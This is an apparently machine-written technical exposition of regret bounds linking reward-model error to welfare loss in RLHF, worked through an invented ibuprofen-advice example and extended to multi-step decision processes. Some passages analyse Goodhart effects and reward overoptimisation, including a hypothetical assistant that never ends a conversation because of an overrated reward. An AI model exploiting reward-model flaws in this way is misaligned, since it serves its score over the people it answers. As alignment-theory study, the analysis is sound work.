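# Regret bounds relating reward-model error to true welfare loss

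## True welfare, learned reward and regret

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's outputs by how good people would probably find them. Asking people to judge every output would be too slow and expensive, so developers train or steer the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The scores contain errors, so a system that maximises them will sometimes serve people less well than it could have. A regret bound is a mathematical upper limit on this shortfall, given the size of the errors.

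Suppose a person asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets. The assistant drafts three responses, a reward model scores them, and the assistant sends the highest-scoring one. Response A describes the possible interaction and lists the signs that warrant consulting a pharmacist. Response B is smoother and more reassuring but omits one of those signs. Response C is a refusal. The person acts on the response they receive and bears the consequences. The figures below are invented.

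| Response | True welfare U | Learned reward Û | Error e = Û − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (careful) | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| B (reassuring) | 0.72 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| C (refusal) | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 |

The assistant sends B, because 0.77 is the highest score. A would have left the person better off by 0.08.

### Definitions

An *outcome* is a prompt x together with the response y that the person receives. What happens afterwards is uncertain, so the welfare of an outcome is the average over what might follow.

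*True welfare*, U(x, y), is the quantity that ought to be maximised. Usually nobody can observe it directly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) takes it to be the average of what different users privately value. The mathematics does not depend on this choice, so a reader who thinks welfare is something other than preference can substitute that.

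The *learned reward*, Û(x, y), is the reward model's estimate of U. The *error function* is e(x, y) = Û(x, y) − U(x, y), which is positive where the reward model overrates an outcome.

A *policy* π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response in each situation. Its true value is its average welfare,

V(π) = E[U(x, y)], with x from the prompts the system meets and y from π.

Its predicted value V̂(π) is the same average with Û in place of U. The *greedy* policy, π̂, always sends the top-scoring response. In the example, V̂(π̂) = 0.77 and V(π̂) = 0.72.

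*Regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen:

Regret(π̂) = max over π of V(π) − V(π̂).

Here the regret is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define regret this way in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) define suboptimality the same way in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Regret compares only the available options, so if the assistant had never drafted A, sending B would have carried no regret, though the person would have fared no better. Low regret therefore means that the system did nearly as well as its options allowed, and the outcome may still be bad.

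### How comparisons become a reward

Developers do not have a column of true welfare figures to train on. Mostly they collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these marks into scores. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

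P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards in this way to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They compared the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

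Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. In the standard method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, then adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes most strongly. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

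All of this teaches the model to predict what labellers choose, and labellers can be wrong about what is good for the person who asked. The InstructGPT labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users intended. If one unit of welfare corresponds to 10 units of score in the ibuprofen example, labellers who tracked welfare would prefer A to B with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. Suppose the reassuring tone sways some of them, so that labellers actually prefer B 55% of the time. An exact Bradley–Terry fit then puts B ahead by 0.2 units of score, which corresponds to its lead of 0.02 in the table. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that this happens whenever a systematic bias shifts the probability of a choice and a reward model fits the shifted probability exactly. The model absorbs the whole shift as a change in its reward difference. More comparisons from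 the same labellers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

### Why the scores need a scale and an offset

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to the ibuprofen question leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. This is a problem when combining several reward models by taking their minimum or median, because one model may come out lowest merely because its constant is low. That paper's remedy is a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimate converges to the real reward, but only up to an additive constant,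 so more data will not recover the constant.

The missing constant does not affect which response the greedy policy chooses, because the policy compares only responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract each prompt's average score from its responses' scores, leaving only the differences between responses. They show that a bound on the error in these centred scores gives a bound on regret, provided the data cover the relevant responses. They also compare fitting numerical ratings directly with fitting the differences between them. If all ratings for a prompt share the same disturbance, fitting differences cancels it, whereas fitting the ratings directly can leave a penalty in the error bound. For linear reward models, however, taking differences can increase statistical noise by more than it reduces bias.

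Comparisons fix the scale of the scores only relative to how consistent the labellers are. Doubling every score changes the predictions, since a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 and the predicted rate of agreement rises from 73% to 88%. But one point is just the gap at which labellers agree 73% of the time, so if they became twice as consistent, the fitted gaps would double with no change in anyone's welfare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what can be learned from unlimited comparisons. If labellers make errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, with a known noise level, the size of the gaps can be inferred from the error rates, whereas comparisons by labellers who never err reveal only the order. Noisy labellers are therefore more informative, but only if their noise has the form that the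 model assumes.

Developers normalise rewards mainly to keep training stable. Christiano and colleagues normalised theirs to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. The InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips that annotators had compared. An error of 0.05 on the Atari scale is therefore a full standard deviation, enough to reorder much of the ranking, whereas on a raw Bradley–Terry scale it would change the chance of winning an even comparison from 50% to 51%.

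Throughout what follows, therefore, welfare runs from 0, the worst feasible outcome, to 1, the best. Given any raw measure of welfare W, the conversion is

U = (W − W_worst) / (W_best − W_worst).

Utility in the standard theory of choice under risk has no natural zero or unit, and fixing these two points supplies both. An error of 0.05 is now one twentieth of the distance from the worst feasible outcome to the best. The learned reward has to go on the same scale, as Û(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x) with a > 0, but comparisons within a prompt determine neither a nor b(x) in units of welfare. Setting a requires outside information, such as a few outcomes whose welfare people have assessed directly. The offset b(x) doesn't affect which response ranks highest, so an analyst who cares only about regret may choose the value that minimizes the largest error. The table uses this value, since the errors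 on A and B are equal and opposite, and any shift of the Û column would push one of them beyond 0.05 in absolute value.

Under this convention, if the feasible outcomes include somebody's death, most everyday answers will sit close together near the top of the scale, perhaps a thousandth apart, and an error of 0.05 will far exceed the differences between them. The size of an error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes mark the two ends of the scale.

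### Reward error, value error and regret

Readers of this literature easily run three quantities together. Reward error is e(x, y), and belongs to a single outcome. Value error belongs to a single policy, and is the gap between how well the reward model predicts the policy will do and how well it does. It equals the average reward error over the outcomes that the policy produces:

V̂(π) − V(π) = E[e(x, y)], with y from π.

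Regret compares two policies, the one chosen and the best one. The ibuprofen figures show how far the three can come apart.

| Case | Largest reward error | Value error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the response with the highest Û | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Send the highest scorer when the reward model overrates everything by 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

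In the coin toss, the errors on A and B cancel, so the reward model predicts the policy's value perfectly, but the person still loses 0.04 on average. In the last row, the predictions are far too high, but the choice is right. So a guarantee that value error is small does not guarantee that regret is small. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), for example, bounds the gap between a trained policy's measured score and its true one. A developer can use that bound to judge how far to trust the score, but not to judge whether a better policy was available. A developer who sends B can learn the value error by following up with the people who received it, but the regret depends on what A, which nobody received, would have done for them.

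There are also two ways to summarize error. The *sup-norm error* ε is the largest absolute error over all outcomes the system could bring about, which is 0.05 in the table. The *average error* is the mean absolute or root-mean-square error over outcomes drawn from a stated distribution, so it can be small even when the error on a rare outcome is very large.

If a reward model's error is at most ε everywhere, regret is at most 2ε. A small average error does not by itself guarantee low regret, because the policy may favour outcomes that have little weight in the average. Zhu and colleagues study rewards that are linear in known features. They show that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the truth as comparisons accumulate, when error is weighted by the feature differences in the data. But they construct problems in which the greedy policy on that estimate has an expected regret of at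 least 0.1, however many comparisons the data contain.

### What a bound has to cover

The table shows U, but a developer would have only Û and perhaps a justified claim about the size of its error. Suppose the developer knows that no error exceeds 0.05. Then the true welfare of A could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, that of B from 0.72 to 0.82, and that of C from 0.28 to 0.38, in any combination. In some combinations B is the best response, and the regret from sending it is zero. In the least favourable one, A is worth 0.80 and B only 0.72, so the regret is 0.08. A regret bound must hold for every true welfare function consistent with the measured error, so 0.03 would not be a valid bound here, even though regret stays below it in some cases.

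Wang and colleagues formulate this as an optimisation problem. They consider every reward vector within a distance δ of the learned one, and compare the chosen policy with the best policy under each vector. A more familiar cautious approach is to consider the worst value a policy might have, which can lead to a different assessment. If every response available to the assistant would leave the person's welfare at 0.10, the value is low but the regret is zero, because a better reward model would not have helped.

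Tang and colleagues note that a reward model's mean-squared error against the target reward typically cannot be observed from pairwise labels. Developers can observe how often the model predicts a labeller's choice. For InstructGPT, the figure was about 72% for labellers whose comparisons were used in training and about 70% for labellers whose comparisons were not. Neither percentage converts into an error ε on the welfare scale, because the two responses in a wrongly ordered pair may differ by very little or by most of the scale, and the labeller's choice may itself be mistaken. Every regret bound therefore limits the welfare loss only on the condition that the error is no larger than a stated size.

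## Why an error of at most ε everywhere costs at most 2ε

Suppose the learned reward of every response the assistant could send is within ε of that response's true welfare. If the assistant sends the response with the highest learned reward, the person's welfare is at most 2ε lower than it would be with the best response. The loss can reach twice the error because the learned reward may be ε too high for the response sent and ε too low for the best one.

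### The proof

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Let ŷ be the response with the highest learned reward and y* the response with the highest true welfare. Then:

- U(ŷ) ≥ Û(ŷ) − ε, because the reward model overrates ŷ by at most ε;
- Û(ŷ) − ε ≥ Û(y*) − ε, because no response scores higher than ŷ;
- Û(y*) − ε ≥ U(y*) − 2ε, because the reward model underrates y* by at most ε.

Together these give U(ŷ) ≥ U(y*) − 2ε, so the regret, U(y*) − U(ŷ), is at most 2ε.

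In the ibuprofen example, ŷ is the reassuring response B, y* is the careful response A, and ε is 0.05. The chain of inequalities is 0.72 ≥ 0.72 ≥ 0.70 ≥ 0.70. The only slack is the 0.02 by which B outscores A, so the regret is 0.08 rather than the full 2ε = 0.10.

A policy that chooses at random is a lottery over responses, and the same argument covers it. If every error lies between −ε and ε, then so does every average of errors, so V̂(π) is within ε of V(π) for every policy π. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest predicted value and π* the best policy. Then

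V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

This argument doesn't use the number of available responses, so the bound is the same for three responses as for every text a language model could write. But ε itself may well depend on that number. If errors were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest overestimate would average about 0.017 among three responses and about 0.097 among a million. A developer who has checked three responses therefore can't assume that the same ε holds for a million.

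The bound also holds however hard the optimiser searches. A more powerful optimiser can find responses with higher scores, including some that the reward model overrates. But the model's error is at most ε on every response, so even choosing the response with the highest possible score loses at most 2ε of true welfare.

Most optimisers stop short of the maximum. If the predicted value of the chosen policy is within η of the highest available, the middle inequality holds only to within η, and the bound becomes 2ε + η. In the example, an assistant that sent A would miss the highest score by 0.02, so its bound would be 0.12, although its actual regret would be zero.

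*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) gives a bound with the same structure for a planner whose assignments affect which people form ties. The bound combines the errors in estimated welfare with a separate term for how far the returned policy's estimated welfare falls below the maximum. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) treats the optimiser's accuracy as a choice to be made together with the model family and the number of training examples, to minimise total error within a time budget. A crude algorithm can therefore be better than a precise one. With ε at 0.05, cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the bound 2ε + η only from 0.11 to 0.101, so improving the reward model would probably be a better use of effort.

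### Why ε alone cannot give a smaller bound

Suppose two responses have true welfare 0.55 and 0.45, and a reward model scores both 0.50. The error on each is ε = 0.05. If the optimiser breaks the tie in favour of the worse response, the person loses 0.10 in welfare, which is exactly 2ε.

The example also works without the tie. If the worse response has a true welfare of 0.451 and a score of 0.501, the error is still 0.05, but the optimiser now has to choose that response, and the person loses 0.099. The loss can be brought arbitrarily close to 0.10 by shrinking the worse response's lead in score while keeping its error at 0.05.

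No other deterministic rule for choosing a response would avoid this problem. If two responses both score 0.50 and the rule uses only the scores, the one it picks might be worth 0.45 while the other is worth 0.55.

Welfare runs from 0 to 1, so the loss can never exceed 1, and the 2ε bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. For example, a reward model that scored every response 0.50 would have an error of at most 0.5 but would provide no information about which responses are better.

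### When the loss must be smaller

The proof treats the errors on ŷ and y* as if each were as bad as possible. Keeping track of the actual errors gives an exact expression. Since U = Û − e,

U(y*) − U(ŷ) = [e(ŷ) − e(y*)] − [Û(ŷ) − Û(y*)].

The second bracket is ŷ's lead over y* on the learned reward, and this lead cannot be negative. Regret is therefore at most e(ŷ) − e(y*), the error on the chosen response minus the error on the best one. In the ibuprofen example this difference is 0.10, and subtracting B's lead of 0.02 gives the regret of 0.08.

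A reward model that overrates everything by 0.20 causes no regret, although the simple bound would allow a loss of 0.40. The error on the chosen response equals the error on the best response, so the two cancel. They cancel even if the offset differs between prompts, provided the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. The possible loss depends on how much the error varies among responses to the same prompt.

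A developer can't compute e(ŷ) − e(y*) without knowing U, but can see by how much the top-scoring response leads. Call its lead over the runner-up g. If ŷ is in fact the best response, regret is zero. Otherwise the best response trails ŷ by at least g, and the exact expression gives a regret of at most 2ε − g. In either case,

regret ≤ max(0, 2ε − g).

With ε = 0.05 and B's lead of 0.02, the loss is at most 2(0.05) − 0.02 = 0.08, which is the loss in the example. A lead of 0.10 or more would guarantee that the top-scoring response was the best. The same reasoning rules out the refusal, C, because it trails B by 0.44 and errors of at most 0.05 could not make it the best.

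Since g depends only on learned rewards, a developer can compute it for each prompt and average the results. If the leader is at least 0.10 ahead on half of the prompts and 0.02 ahead on the other half, average regret is at most 0.04, less than half the simple bound.

For language models, however, the runner-up will often be nearly the same text as the winner, perhaps with one comma moved, so g is close to zero. The developer can handle this by treating such variants as a group. Suppose every variant in the group has a true welfare within d of the winner's, and the winner outscores every response outside the group by at least g′. Regret is then at most d if the best response is in the group and at most 2ε − g′ if it is outside, so the bound is the larger of the two. The developer needs to justify the value of d with evidence beyond the scores.

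### Which errors matter

Even the refined bound assumes a limit on the error everywhere, including on outcomes that neither the chosen policy nor the best policy would produce. Langlois makes a weaker assumption in the post *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it, and Langlois examines how bad the result can be if the measure is only slightly wrong.

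The argument compares the chosen policy π̂ with any comparator policy π_c, and needs three conditions:

- V(π_c) − V̂(π_c) ≤ a. On average, the learned reward does not underrate the comparator's outcomes by more than a.
- V̂(π_c) − V̂(π̂) ≤ η. The chosen policy does nearly as well as the comparator on the learned reward.
- V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ≤ b. On average, the learned reward does not overrate the chosen policy's outcomes by more than b.

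Adding the three inequalities cancels the two predicted values and leaves V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ a + η + b. Langlois sets all three limits to ε, which gives 3ε. With an exact maximiser, η is zero, and with a sup-norm error of ε, a and b are each at most ε, so the bound is 2ε. Langlois measures a policy by its average reward over the states it visits. For a discounted sum of rewards, the bound would need another factor that depends on the discount rate.

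Each condition restricts error in one direction only. Suppose the reward model scored the refusal C at 0.00 instead of 0.33. Its sup-norm error would rise to 0.30, and the simple bound to 0.60. But the assistant would still send B, and the best response would still be A, so a and b would both stay at 0.05 and their bound at 0.10. Underrating an outcome can do harm only if the comparator produces it, and overrating can do harm only if the chosen policy does. Because an optimiser selects for high scores, it is likely to choose a policy that produces a greatly overrated outcome. Langlois concludes that the learned reward should err on the low side where information is lacking.

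#### Closeness in reward and closeness in description

Langlois illustrates the difference with a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero almost everywhere. The states are the points on a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else.

| Learned reward | Largest error | State the optimiser chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the point 0.999, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
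| 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at 0.999, −10 at 2, 0 elsewhere | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The reward in the top row peaks only 0.001 away from where it should, but the optimiser chooses that peak, at 0.999, where the true reward is zero, and so loses all the reward it could have earned. The reward in the bottom row has a very large error at the point 2, but neither the optimiser nor the best policy goes there. At the point 1 it underrates the outcome by 0.001, so a is 0.001, b is −0.001, and the bound is zero.

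Here ε bounds the error in reward, and two outcomes with similar descriptions may differ greatly in welfare. For example, "this is safe with your tablets" and "this is unsafe with your tablets" differ by only two letters, but a reward model that gave one the score due to the other would have a large ε.

#### Choosing a comparator

The comparator can be a policy other than the best one, and using a known policy makes the learned reward's errors easier to check. Nobody knows which outcomes the best policy would reach, so it is hard to check whether the learned reward underrates them. Developers can usually observe their own policy, and can often observe a person doing the same task. If that person is the comparator, the system can be worse than the person by at most a + η + b. If the system is better than the person, V(π_c) − V(π̂) is negative.

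Langlois sketches a way to learn a reward on this basis, assuming that someone can assess the true reward of whatever a human demonstrator does.

1. Fit a learned reward that does not underrate the human's actions.
2. Find the policy that maximises it, and record what that policy does.
3. Collect more human demonstrations.
4. Lower the learned reward on the policy's recorded actions, without underrating the human's, and repeat from the second step.

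If the process succeeds, the resulting policy does no worse than the human and possibly much better. Langlois calls the proposal "very flawed" and offers it only to show how the conditions might guide a design. One difficulty is that the procedure lowers the score of everything the policy does, so it will discourage improvements as well as errors, and the policy may only imitate the human.

The bound makes no assumption about where the errors come from. If somebody writes text designed to exploit flaws in the reward model, the bound still holds, but with whatever larger b the text produces. A wrong model of the environment could enter through η, because a policy that looks best in the wrong model may earn a low predicted reward in the real environment. A reader commenting on the post objected that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversarial pressure, so it covers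 only "regressional" Goodhart effects, in which choosing the highest value of a noisy measure partly selects for noise. This objection is better understood as a reason to doubt that a, b and η will be small.

#### What one-sided caution gains

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the loss into the same parts for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of recorded decisions. They call the error on the chosen policy's path "spurious correlation", because a poor policy may look good by chance in the records. They call the error on the best policy's path "intrinsic uncertainty", and add a term for imperfect optimisation. Pessimism removes the spurious correlation from the bound by subtracting a penalty that is large where the data are thin. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove the intrinsic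 uncertainty, which depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do.

Subtracting the same ε from every score would achieve nothing, since the ranking would not change. Pessimism makes a difference only where some scores are more reliable than others. Let w(y) be the largest possible error on response y, and let the system maximise the lower estimate Û(y) − w(y), which never exceeds U(y). Call its choice ỹ. Then

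U(ỹ) ≥ Û(ỹ) − w(ỹ) ≥ Û(y*) − w(y*) ≥ U(y*) − 2w(y*).

The bound now depends only on the uncertainty about the best response. For the greedy policy, the bound would be w(ŷ) + w(y*), which also includes the uncertainty about the highest-scoring response.

Suppose labellers have compared many responses like A but few like B, so A's score of 0.75 is accurate to within 0.01 and B's score of 0.77 only to within 0.08. The lower estimates are 0.74 for A and 0.69 for B, so a pessimistic assistant sends A. If A is the best response, the person loses nothing, whereas a greedy assistant would send B and the person could lose up to 0.07. But if B is worth 0.85 and A only 0.74, the person loses 0.11 with the pessimistic assistant and nothing with the greedy one. Pessimism does well if the best response resembles ones the data already cover, but it does not, in general, minimise the largest possible regret.

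### What randomising gains

Choosing at random can lower the largest possible expected regret. If two responses both score 0.50 and ε is 0.05, always sending the same one risks a loss of up to 0.10. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of at most 0.05, because it selects the better response half the time.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Charles Manski, 2022) treats the general case of two options, A and B, when either might be better. Suppose A could be better than B by at most M_A, and B better than A by at most M_B. A deterministic choice can at best limit the loss to the smaller of M_A and M_B. Choosing B with probability M_B / (M_A + M_B) equalises the expected loss in the two worst cases and reduces it to M_A·M_B / (M_A + M_B). A rule that minimises the largest regret therefore always randomises here.

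If every error is at most 0.05, ibuprofen response A could be better than B by up to 0.08, or B could be better than A by up to 0.12. The rule sends B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. This reduces the largest possible expected regret from 0.08, the figure for always sending B, to 0.048.

Wang and colleagues give an exact formula for any number of responses. Let π_i be the probability that the policy sends response i. When each error can be as large as ε, the largest possible regret is

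max over i of { Û_i − V̂(π) + 2ε(1 − π_i) }.

The term Û_i − V̂(π) is the apparent advantage of always sending response i. The rest of the bound comes from the worst case, in which the reward model underrates response i by ε and overrates all the others by ε. Response i is then better than its score by ε, while the policy's response is better than its score by ε with probability π_i and worse by ε otherwise. The true advantage of always sending response i therefore exceeds the apparent one by 2ε(1 − π_i).

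If n responses have the same score, Û_i − V̂(π) is zero for each. A policy that always sends one of them has a worst-case regret of 2ε. A policy that gives each a probability of 1/n has a worst-case regret of 2ε(1 − 1/n), and no other policy does better, because every policy gives some response a probability of 1/n or less. With ε at 0.05, randomising lowers the worst case from 0.1 to 0.05 for two responses, but only to 0.09 for ten and 0.099 for a hundred.

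When scores differ, the best mixture gives higher-scoring responses more probability. Wang and colleagues derive this mixture for a limit on the total error across all responses to a prompt, and show that a limit of ε on each response leads to the same policy as a limit of 2ε on the total. Each response below the top one gets a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and the top response gets the rest. In the ibuprofen example the threshold is 0.71, so A gets (0.75 − 0.71) / 0.10, or 40%, and C gets nothing. The policy approaches the greedy one as the permitted error shrinks, and approaches equal probabilities for all responses as it grows.

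When two responses' scores differ by g, where g is less than 2ε, the worst-case regret is ε − g²/(4ε) for the best mixture and 2ε − g for the greedy policy. Both fall to zero as g reaches 2ε, so randomising helps most when the scores are close.

No rule can reduce the greedy policy's worst-case regret by more than half. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, study problems such as finding the cheapest route when each cost lies in a known interval. They prove that treating every cost as the midpoint of its interval gives a worst-case regret at most twice that of the best randomised rule. When every error is at most ε, the learned reward is the midpoint of the interval that contains true welfare, so the same bound applies to maximising the learned reward, and two options with tied scores reach it.

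The gain applies only to the expected loss, and Mastin and colleagues point out that randomising increases the variance. Each person who asks about ibuprofen receives one response, and the 40% who receive A could lose as much as 0.12 if B is better. If everyone received B, no one would lose more than 0.08. Randomising also means giving different answers to people who ask the same question, which a developer may find hard to justify to those who receive the worse one.

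### From one person to many

A decision may affect many people, not only the person who asked. Suppose the learned reward for each of n people is within ε of that person's true welfare under every outcome. The error in average welfare is the average of the individual errors, so it is also at most ε. If the system maximises the estimated average, the loss in average welfare is at most 2ε, and the loss in total welfare is at most 2εn. If ε is 0.05 and n is one million, the total loss could be 100,000 units, where one unit is the difference in welfare between the worst and best feasible outcomes for one person.

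Averaging over more people lowers the error only if individual errors tend to cancel. If they are independent, the error in the average for any given outcome will usually be far below ε. If the reward model makes the same mistake about everybody, for example because labellers generally favour a reassuring tone, the errors don't cancel and a welfare loss of the full 2ε remains possible.

The error may also be larger for some people than for others. Suppose it is at most 0.05 for 90% of those affected but could be as high as 0.50 for the other 10%, perhaps because few labellers understood their circumstances. The error in average welfare is then at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095, so the loss in average welfare is at most 0.19, nearly double the bound of 0.10 that would hold if the error were at most 0.05 for everyone.

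These bounds apply to average welfare, so they don't limit how much a particular person can lose. Suppose one policy gives two people welfare of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are equal, so choosing either policy has zero regret, but one person is 0.8 worse off than under the other policy. A bound on the loss in average welfare can protect individuals only if the measure of true welfare gives weight to how welfare is distributed among them.

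## Applying the bound to decisions made over many steps

An assistant usually makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. In the ibuprofen example, the person will probably reply differently to advice to call a pharmacist than to a vague reassurance. Errors in the learned reward can then add up over the conversation. The possible loss grows with the length of the conversation, but so does the largest possible total welfare, so the loss remains the same fraction of that total.

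The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. It earns a reward U(s, a), here between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a conversational agent, whose state is the transcript so far and whose action is the next statement it makes. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

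V(π) = E[U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …].

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. It can be interpreted as meaning that the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts 100 steps on average. The highest value a policy can have is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this example, which requires earning the full reward of 1 at every step.

### Adding up the reward errors

Suppose the learned reward Û(s, a) is within ε of U(s, a) for every state and action. The reward at step t counts with weight γᵗ, so its error changes the predicted value of a policy by at most γᵗε. Summing over all steps gives

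|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The one-step proof applies with ε/(1 − γ) in place of ε, so regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 out of a possible 100.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose the assistant's first reply permanently commits it to one of two courses. One course is worth 0.51 at every step and the other 0.49, but the reward model scores both at 0.50. If the optimiser picks the worse course, the person loses 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 2 over 100 steps.

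Other ways of combining rewards give different factors. The last column uses ε = 0.01, with γ = 0.99 or a length of H = 100 steps.

| What the system maximises | Largest possible value | Regret at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 1/(1 − γ) | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 out of 100 |
| Sum over H steps | H | 2εH | 2 out of 100 |
| Average per step | 1 | 2ε | 0.02 out of 1 |
| One score for the whole history, with error at most ε | 1 | 2ε | 0.02 out of 1 |

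*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses the same distinction in a longer proof. An error of at most α in each payoff changes the average over T steps by at most α, but can change the discounted sum over T steps by as much as Tα.

In the last row of the table, the reward model gives a single score to a complete history, such as a whole conversation. A policy is then a lottery over histories, so the one-step bound applies without a horizon factor. For the same reason, the bound for a reward model that scores complete responses does not grow with the number of words in them, even though a language model writes them piece by piece. Accuracy on whole histories is a weaker requirement than accuracy at every step. If the error in each step's reward is at most ε, the error in the average reward is also at most ε, but a model can score every whole conversation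 accurately and still assign the reward to the wrong replies.

#### When 2% of the range is too much

A loss of 2% of the range is small only if the available policies differ by much more than that. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 when it books a trip and nothing at any other time. No policy has a value above 1, so a regret bound of 2 is uninformative. A reward model with ε = 0.01 could score every turn of idle conversation at 0.01. Chatting forever would then have a predicted value of 1, while booking the trip at once might score only 0.99, so the assistant would never book the trip and would earn nothing. If the reward model instead scored whole conversations to within 0.01, the loss could not exceed 0.02.

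Discounting can also make a failure look small. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, point out that a policy that never reaches its goal may have nearly the same discounted value as one that does. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps adds only about 0.007 to the value, so a policy that never earned it would have a regret of about 0.007 despite failing the task completely. A developer who cares about distant outcomes therefore has to choose γ and the size of the rewards so that missing those outcomes produces a large regret.

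### Constant errors can now change decisions

A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount causes no regret in a single decision, but it can over many steps, because the assistant's replies influence which prompts arrive later.

Suppose the person has their answer, and the assistant can either end the conversation or continue it with another question. The person's welfare is 0.50 per step once the conversation is over and 0.49 per step while it continues. The reward model scores the time after the conversation correctly but overrates every reply during it by 0.02. This error doesn't change the ranking of possible questions at any given turn, but it makes continuing appear to be worth 0.51 per step. The assistant therefore never ends the conversation, and the person loses 0.01 per step, or 1 in total.

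Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal such an error, because they don't determine each prompt's offset b(x). In a problem with many steps, ε has to include errors in these offsets, so a developer needs some evidence that compares different situations, such as comparisons between whole conversations with the same opening.

A constant error remains harmless if it applies at every step forever, including after the conversation ends, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's value. In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024), Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues obtain potentially tighter bounds by allowing for shifts and rescalings of the cost at each step.

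### Errors in predicted long-run reward

Many systems learn to predict long-run reward directly and then take the action with the highest prediction. The *action value* Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let Q̂ be the system's prediction of Q*, and let ε_Q be the largest error in Q̂ over all states and actions.

Singh and Yee prove that choosing the action with the highest Q̂ in every state loses at most

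2ε_Q/(1 − γ)

from any starting state. This looks the same as the bound for reward error, but the two errors are on different scales. With γ = 0.99, a one-step reward lies between 0 and 1, while an action value can be as high as 100.

Their main theorem concerns predicted *state values*, the best total reward obtainable from each state. It assumes the system knows the true reward of each action and the probabilities of the next states, and uses its predictions only for what happens after that. If those predictions are within ε_V of the truth, the loss is at most 2γε_V/(1 − γ), which is tighter than the bound in Bertsekas (1987) by a factor of γ. If the system also misjudges immediate rewards by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε_V + 2α)/(1 − γ).

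#### The proof for action values

Let L be the largest gap, over all starting states, between the optimal value and the greedy policy's value. In a state s, let a* be the best action and b the action with the highest Q̂.

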